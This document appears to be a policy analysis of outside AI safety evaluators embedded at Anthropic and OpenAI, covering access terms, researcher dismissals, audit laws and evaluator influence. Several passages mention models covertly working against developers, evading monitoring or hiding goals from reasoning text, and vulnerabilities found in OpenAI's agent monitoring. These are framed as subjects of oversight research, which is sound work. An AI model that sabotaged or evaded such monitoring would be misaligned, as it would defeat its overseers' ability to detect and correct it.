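Publication terms varied before the autumn. METR didn't need anyone's approval to publish the Frontier Risk Report in May. A month later, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text.

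Both companies promised more in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

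Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, a condition Accenture would be unlikely to meet at Anthropic. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

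The companies offered less in private negotiations than they had promised, according to Reuters. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have had company employees watch evaluators work, and another would have barred anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

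One person said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. The sources were anonymous, but Reuters had also seen a contract whose wording could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

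The companies dispute less of the story than their replies might suggest. Anthropic confirms that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and the lowest of its three tiers includes those rights. OpenAI's denial covers only the full text and doesn't address how much evidence the company could remove by calling it confidential.

On 14 October METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication, and let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Under the agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. METR said its report would describe its access and its limitations.

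Those terms meet most of what METR had asked for, though Reuters did not report whether METR can interview staff in private. Readers would also find it hard to judge disputed redactions. If METR said that Anthropic had removed something important and Anthropic answered that it was a trade secret, neither could show the public the passage, so someone independent of both would have to read it.

Reuters' main report says METR cannot see customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture. A shorter Reuters item carried by CNA says instead that Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details. Both may be true, because someone working in the building could learn a protected detail by accident, and Anthropic could then redact it.

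### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, while it was negotiating with evaluators. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the incident. Jasmine Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He also said, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

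Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had failed to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI said that all three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. They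 agreed with the letter that the industry needs to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and promised to embed outside assessors.

METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders can't tell whether the stated reasons were genuine. A company is entitled to punish leaks, but an embedded evaluator learns a lot from what employees volunteer, and Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Unexplained dismissals could have that effect even if every one was justified. Clear written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would help both sides.

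Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but it has not done so. On 22 October, METR announced in its *Updates* that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In November OpenAI agreed to further work with METR.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

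On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said the agreements were partly a way to meet its commitments under a voluntary accord signed at the White House. The organisations would receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

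| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not specified | One training run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | No published results on internal-only models |
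| Goodfire | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training | Not specified | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI comes close to the training-run assessments Apollo proposed in July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will have access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened during training, which correspond to the three tiers of Apollo's proposal. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

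The rules on conversations with employees are much tighter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in people's memories.

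OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with something uncomfortable to report would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge, a few weeks after the dismissals. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to employees it didn't select in advance.

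Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that was due to start in early December. Under the plan, Transluce's staff work on site and read reasoning text from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce acknowledges that this access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests were refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and equipment.

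The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. This removes much of the value of embedding evaluators, since outsiders may eventually test a released model but have no other way to learn about one that never leaves the company. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. So at least one body outside OpenAI's management will see any evidence withheld from the public, though that body is part of OpenAI's foundation.

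METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depended on agreement about its scope.

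Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Better interpretability tools could still make OpenAI's models safer, but that would not make the work an independent check on the company.

Critics compared the programme with Altman's promise in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk properly to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

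The critics are right that these terms fall short of employee-like access. Transluce says this about its own agreement, and METR's team at Anthropic has much broader access. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Still, the agreements give outsiders access to training records that they had rarely, if ever, seen a year earlier. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will help show whether the relationships deepen.

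### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's placement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The two arrangements are most alike in the daily work, where evaluators and examiners can both read internal records as they appear, ask staff about them and return to a problem weeks later.

Bank examiners and METR have very different powers. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can demand records and order the bank to correct serious problems, and the bank can't make the examiner leave. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and if it finds something dangerous it can tell the company and the public but cannot order anyone to act. METR does have more freedom to speak publicly, because examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential.

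The team's small size also weakens the comparison with bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He argued that large banks get whole teams of examiners and a process refined over decades, while six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He suggested judging Anthropic by whether the team grows as its models become more capable.

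METR would struggle to supply many more people. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so the placement already takes more than 12% of them. Putting six people into each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24, or about half. GovAI says embedded assessment needs more evaluators, without lowering standards of expertise or independence.

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may start to adopt its assumptions about which risks matter. Rotation is a common remedy for examiners who become too close to their hosts, and it would bring in people who don't yet share those assumptions. But each new evaluator needs months to learn the systems, and each departure adds to the number of outsiders who know the company's secrets. Developers worried about leaks will probably prefer a small, stable team. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*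 lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among the company's protocols for assessors.

Rotation also wouldn't remove the dependence that METR and Redwood described after the Hugging Face investigation, because any replacement would know that the company could end the arrangement. A bank examiner may grow friendly with a bank, but the examination doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

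### Few insiders or many outsiders

A company could instead give many outside groups modest access. Goyal, Cen and Ho describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal and many auditors who see less but are more independent. The better choice depends on where evidence of a problem would appear.

Suppose an embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, while each of 20 outside groups has only a 5% chance. If the outsiders' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds it is:

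1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Twenty weak searches would then do slightly better than one strong search. This is plausible for a flaw that any user could trigger, such as bad advice in a language the developer rarely tests. The advantage shrinks if the outside groups use similar methods, because they would tend to miss the same flaws. If a flaw leaves traces only in training records or internal logs, no outsider can find it, so adding more outsiders doesn't help.

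Embedded teams are most useful for examining a company's internal use of AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with how developers monitor their agents, what security controls and permissions apply to those agents, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends continuous work, public reports at least every three months, and the same access as staff who do similar assessments. METR's placement comes close to the recommended access, while OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months are not continuous.

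Outsiders can also check one another's work on a released model, because if two groups disagree about how it behaves, a third can rerun the test. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat what METR does there, so a mistake or a lenient judgement by the six could go unnoticed. Hiring several assessors with narrow assignments, as OpenAI does, reduces its reliance on any one organisation only if the assignments overlap. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour in training, so it may be possible to compare their findings. At Anthropic, a second team could independently examine a sample of the records METR has reviewed.

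## Which laws require companies to admit outside evaluators?

METR works inside Anthropic by agreement. A legal duty could make such work depend less on a company's goodwill, but legal duties differ greatly in what they let outsiders do. Suppose a model disables part of the software that monitors it. If the law required reporting, the developer would have to tell a public authority. If it required audits, an outsider could check whether the developer had followed its safety procedures. If it required developers to open their systems to researchers, an outsider could choose a question, such as whether training had rewarded the behaviour, and examine the records.

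The main EU and US laws on frontier AI mostly impose reporting duties. The table covers the instruments that go further and the EU's data-access rules for online platforms, which are the closest existing model for a researcher's right of access.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What the outsider may see | Who chooses the outsider | What the public gets | Start | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
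| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | "Adequate" access and information | The developer | At most a summary of the safety report | August 2025 | None under the Code itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | The model and its source code | The European Commission | No general duty to publish | August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
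| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The developer, which may pay | Summary and redacted report | January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), annual audit | Frontier developers above a lower revenue and spending threshold | Materials, records, staff and systems | The developer, which may pay | Summary and redacted report | One year after enactment | Up to $1 million a day |
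| FRONTIER Act (bill), continuing assessment | The very largest frontier developers | The same, including internal use of models | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | Summary and redacted report at least every six months | One year after the first suitable licence | Up to $1 million a day |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Data needed to study systemic risks | A regulator, which vets each applicant | The researcher's results, free of charge | October 2025 for non-public data | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

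### What "adequate" means in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act but can do so by other means.

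Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and to give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code, access can include activations, gradients, word probabilities, reasoning text and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Information can include "relevant training data, test sets, and past model evaluation results", and resources can include "compute budgets, staffing, engineering budgets and support". Signatories also need an evaluator's express permission to store or analyse its test questions and the model's answers.

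This list is unusually generous and names training data explicitly. But the items are examples, so a developer can argue that a particular evaluation needs less. The institute's comparison of models from 2025 records no company giving outsiders activations or gradients. OpenAI provided the fullest access it lists, an interface to a version of GPT-5 without refusal training. The Commission could not yet fine anyone when those models came out, so the comparison can't show how companies behave under enforcement.

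The Code exempts a signatory from using outside evaluators if its model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't secure qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. There are perhaps a few hundred full-time specialists in the world, so a developer on a tight schedule could plausibly claim that nobody suitable was free.

The Code also covers research after release. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the released model, its reasoning text and a version with few safeguards. They agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. This protection from retaliation is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

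The Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a model if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover that refused could be fined up to €600 million.

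Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. METR already advises the AI Office under contract, so the Commission could plausibly appoint a safety organisation. Article 92 gives no access to organisations that the Commission doesn't appoint.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing and controlling catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 also requires them to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Neither state requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law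 firm Davis Wright Tremaine. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

Two other Californian proposals concern auditors. AB 1405, as the state Assembly passed it in 2025, would require AI auditors to join a public register and limit their conflicts of interest. SB 813, as introduced that year, would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Neither version would force developers to admit outside evaluators, but the legal protection in SB 813 would give them a reason to.

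The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026.

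The auditor's main task is to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's transparency rules, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running one automated test for biological risk. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and acted on the result, but the developer may pass the audit even if the test is too weak to reveal a real danger. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, and this assessment could expose some weaknesses of this kind, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to test any model.

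The developer has to provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The text does not mention staff interviews or model queries, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that it counts as reasonably necessary material. The developer can require the auditor to work on site, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

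The developer also chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a joint business group like that of Anthropic and Accenture would disqualify an auditor. The Act also doesn't stop a dissatisfied developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year.

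Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the Act gives them no clear right to the full report. That makes it hard for anyone except the developer and the auditor to tell whether a redaction was fair.

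Only the attorney general can seek a penalty over a missing audit. A first violation costs at most $1 million, not much more than the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit at their lowest Assurance Level. The penalty clause lists failure to have an audit done but does not separately mention withholding material from the auditor, though the attorney general could reasonably argue that an audit without the necessary material doesn't count. The Act also penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, so an auditor's findings could lead to a fine.

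Illinois protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations to public authorities or to certain people inside the company, but the law does not mention outside evaluators. An engineer who told METR about a disabled monitoring system would have to rely on other laws for protection. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that this is a practical concern.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

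The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two layers of outside checking. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. These are frontier developers that had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor's right of access would expressly include staff and systems.

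Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would continuously assess whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, including for models used only internally. This would fill the main gap in the Illinois audit, because an IVO could find a developer's plan inadequate even if the developer had followed it.

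The bill defines adequate measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no established way to make that comparison. One IVO might count faster medical research as a benefit large enough to justify a small chance of catastrophe, while another might not, and both could defend their answer. The Commerce Department would have to approve each IVO's methods before licensing it, which might narrow the range of answers.

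Several of the bill's rules address problems that evaluators have met in voluntary arrangements:

| Problem | Rule for IVOs in the July version |
|---|---|
| The developer sees and edits findings first | The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time |
| Nobody independent can check redactions | A Commerce official can read the full report and rule on a disputed redaction |
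| Readers don't know what an evaluator could not see | The report must describe any material limit on scope, access or information |
| The developer delays or refuses access | Each day of a violation can cost up to $1 million |

On these terms, refusing for 30 days could cost a developer $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the bill would let the developer pick its IVO from the licensed bodies, and would leave most rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. Regulators would need to decide whether free tokens, consulting fees or past employment at a developer counted against them.

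An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

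US HB9925 went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its two lead sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte, told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier audits, and its sponsors named the Illinois law as one of its targets. On 19 November his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revision that would let states keep more protective rules. The full revised text was still unavailable ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

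If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers in that session. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for frontier safety rules but describes the timing as uncertain, because a Republican president would have to sign them.

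The American AI Security Act, a competing proposal introduced on 10 November, would give access to the government instead of independent organisations. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine covered models before release, normally for up to 30 days. Co-sponsor Josh Gottheimer argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a good reason to involve the government in testing for weapons risks, but a weaker reason to involve it in testing for deception or poor internal controls, which evaluators can often study without classified information.

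For now, federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could turn its auditor away without breaking any law.

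### How researchers get data from online platforms

Under all the American laws and bills above, the developer or the government chooses the evaluators. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead lets researchers propose their own studies. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, or to examine whether a platform's countermeasures work.

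To be vetted, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A regulator in the researcher's own country can make an initial assessment, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.

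If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researcher's need, such as analysis on a protected machine when trade secrets are at risk. The regulator then has 15 days to decide, so the platform can't refuse access on its own by citing trade secrets.

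Researchers could first apply for non-public data on 29 October 2025, after the Commission adopted detailed rules. Regulators have up to 80 working days to consider an application, so even the first applicants could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision. The Commission first enforced a simpler right in the same article, which lets researchers collect data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of research, which suggests that a platform can resist for a long time even when the data is public.

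Article 40 doesn't give researchers access to most AI training data. The right applies only to certain platforms and search engines, and selling a model through an API doesn't legally count as running either. Google and Meta own services that qualify, but the right doesn't extend to the rest of either company. A chatbot with a large enough search function can also qualify, and researchers could then request usage records relevant to its risks. To get the pretraining data, they would still have to show that it was necessary for studying a risk from the search service, and the developer would almost certainly claim that the data was a trade secret.

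A similar right for AI would have helped in Anthropic's pilot with usage data, where the company chose the partners and had the final say over which results to share. A regulator could have made both decisions. The drawback would be delay, since an 80-day review suits a study of last year's conversations much better than a test of a model due for release in two weeks.

### The case for and against compulsion

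Compulsory access would help most at companies that don't want to be examined. The developers that currently invite evaluators are probably not a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute found little or no outside testing at five of the nine developers it compared in 2026. A legal duty would also let evaluators plan. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that METR, Apollo and Transluce rely on whatever access they can negotiate, and that licensed verification would attract investment and talent to the work.

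Cost is a weak objection for the companies these rules cover. A $600,000 audit would equal 0.12% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold, though staff time would add to this. The trade association CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the estimate is based on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of auditing a handful of developers.

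Leaks are a more serious objection, because each audit gives more people access to sensitive material, and attackers have already targeted METR. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both allow developers to impose security rules on auditors, but those rules can weaken the audit. An auditor who is not allowed to copy anything can read a policy and check a few records against it, but would struggle to search a million log entries for a pattern unless the developer provided suitable tools on site.

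The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve by law. The FRONTIER Act therefore delays the duty to hire an IVO until one year after the first licensed body has room for a client, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. If the Commerce Department lowered its standards to get the system started, developers could satisfy the law with auditors who didn't understand the models. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would make the work much easier to insure, but it would also remove one reason to be careful, which the threat of losing a licence would have to replace.

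Compulsory audits can also become a formality. This is a greater risk under the Illinois law than under the FRONTIER Act, because the Illinois law mostly measures developers against plans they write themselves. A paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that the industry could capture its auditors and that audit rules could protect large companies from competitors (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The revenue thresholds reduce the burden on smaller developers but do not prevent capture. The paper also notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. A right modelled on Article 40 could cover both kinds of harm, because researchers would propose the questions.

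Bogen says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 14 days to tell its IVO how it planned to respond to a recommendation. The IVO would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate, and the government would receive that opinion. The bill itself would not require the developer to adopt the recommendation, although later regulations could. Unless a catastrophe was imminent, a developer told that its safeguards were inadequate could explain why it disagreed and continue without changing them.

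## Do outside organisations change what companies do?

An outside organisation that finds a serious problem usually can't make the developer fix it, so its influence depends on what the developer chooses to do. That influence is easy to overstate, because the developer may already have planned to do what the organisation recommended. Documenting influence requires a dated recommendation, a later change by the developer, and evidence linking the two, such as a statement by the developer or two drafts that differ where the organisation objected.

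What changed also matters, since rewording a report is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model. And this test misses some influence. A company that knows an outsider will read its risk assessment may write it more carefully from the start, and outsiders never see what it would have written otherwise.

### Responsible scaling policies

In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, described the basic components of a responsible scaling policy (RSP). A company with such a policy states in advance which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards, and what it will do if a model reaches them before the safeguards are ready. In February 2025 METR published a list of companies with safety policies, naming Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

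The order of events suggests that METR had some influence, but there are other explanations. Anthropic had published its own policy a week before METR's post. Around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all eight companies had also promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. METR probably helped shape what the policies contain, but it would be hard to show that any particular company wrote one because of METR.

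In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the strictest part of its policy, a promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its commitments might lead to a treaty or legislation, but that neither had happened. California had begun to require safety frameworks from large developers the month before, but it lets each developer write its own.

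Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of the responsible scaling policy (RSP) idea, said the old commitments created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments, for little safety benefit. This matters to evaluators because a company's staff have a strong reason not to find a dangerous capability if finding it would halt the company's work.

Anthropic promises to keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim accepted that Anthropic's reasoning made sense on its own terms, but concluded that voluntary commitments won't work. Published safety policies have lasted longer than the promise to pause, and METR had no way to hold Anthropic to that promise.

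### What OpenAI did with 17 recommendations

There is much better evidence that METR's review of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, influenced OpenAI. Because anyone would be able to fine-tune the model, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful purposes itself before the release and tested whether the altered version reached the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR and other outsiders reviewed the method.

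OpenAI kept the review narrow. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or add new ones, and be feasible within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights at all. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and later counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to bring out the model's capabilities | 7 | 5 |
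| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

These add up to 8, although OpenAI says it incorporated 9. METR marked 6 of the 17 as urgent, and considers 5 of those implemented and 1 partly addressed.

Several of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten experts on all of the company's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a small error in that test could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as High. METR asked for further checks, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version because an earlier version had overestimated their performance. METR also asked OpenAI to fine-tune gpt-oss on material more like the test, and OpenAI responded by adding biology protocols into which o3 had inserted errors.

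The corrected test made the models look less capable, while the extra training could only have made gpt-oss look more capable. OpenAI therefore followed some advice that could have counted against a release. METR's count is a little generous because it marked one request as implemented when OpenAI had only partly met it. METR had asked for graphs showing how results in biology and cybersecurity changed with more computing per answer, but OpenAI published them for only one test.

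OpenAI did not publish clear criteria for classing a model as High. It said it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI used the model card, the document it published with the model, to explain why it declined other recommendations.

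Without the criteria, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI applied its own standard or adjusted it to fit the result. METR had also planned to compare the published paper with an earlier draft when describing how OpenAI responded on this point. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. Drafts are among the best evidence of what a company changed because of an evaluator, so keeping them confidential can hide the company's concessions as well as its refusals.

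The review meets the test for influence on OpenAI's experiments, though METR shares the credit with the other reviewers. It is not evidence of influence on the release itself, which was outside the review's scope.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in a series of reports that the risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed these reports, in whole or in part, since 2025. The table covers four of the reviews.

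| METR's review | Main dispute | What Anthropic changed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Whether the model could pursue bad goals without revealing them in its reasoning text | Added a disclosure and revised its arguments before publication | METR says Anthropic added the disclosure on its recommendation |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough | Sent METR a revised report three weeks after the first version | Two versions, each with its own review |
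| May 2026, automated research | Whether a staff survey supported the conclusion | Was expected to correct its account of the survey | METR's review of the expected correction |
| November 2026, automated research | Whether research had already sped up past a warning threshold | Declared the threshold met five days later | Timing only |

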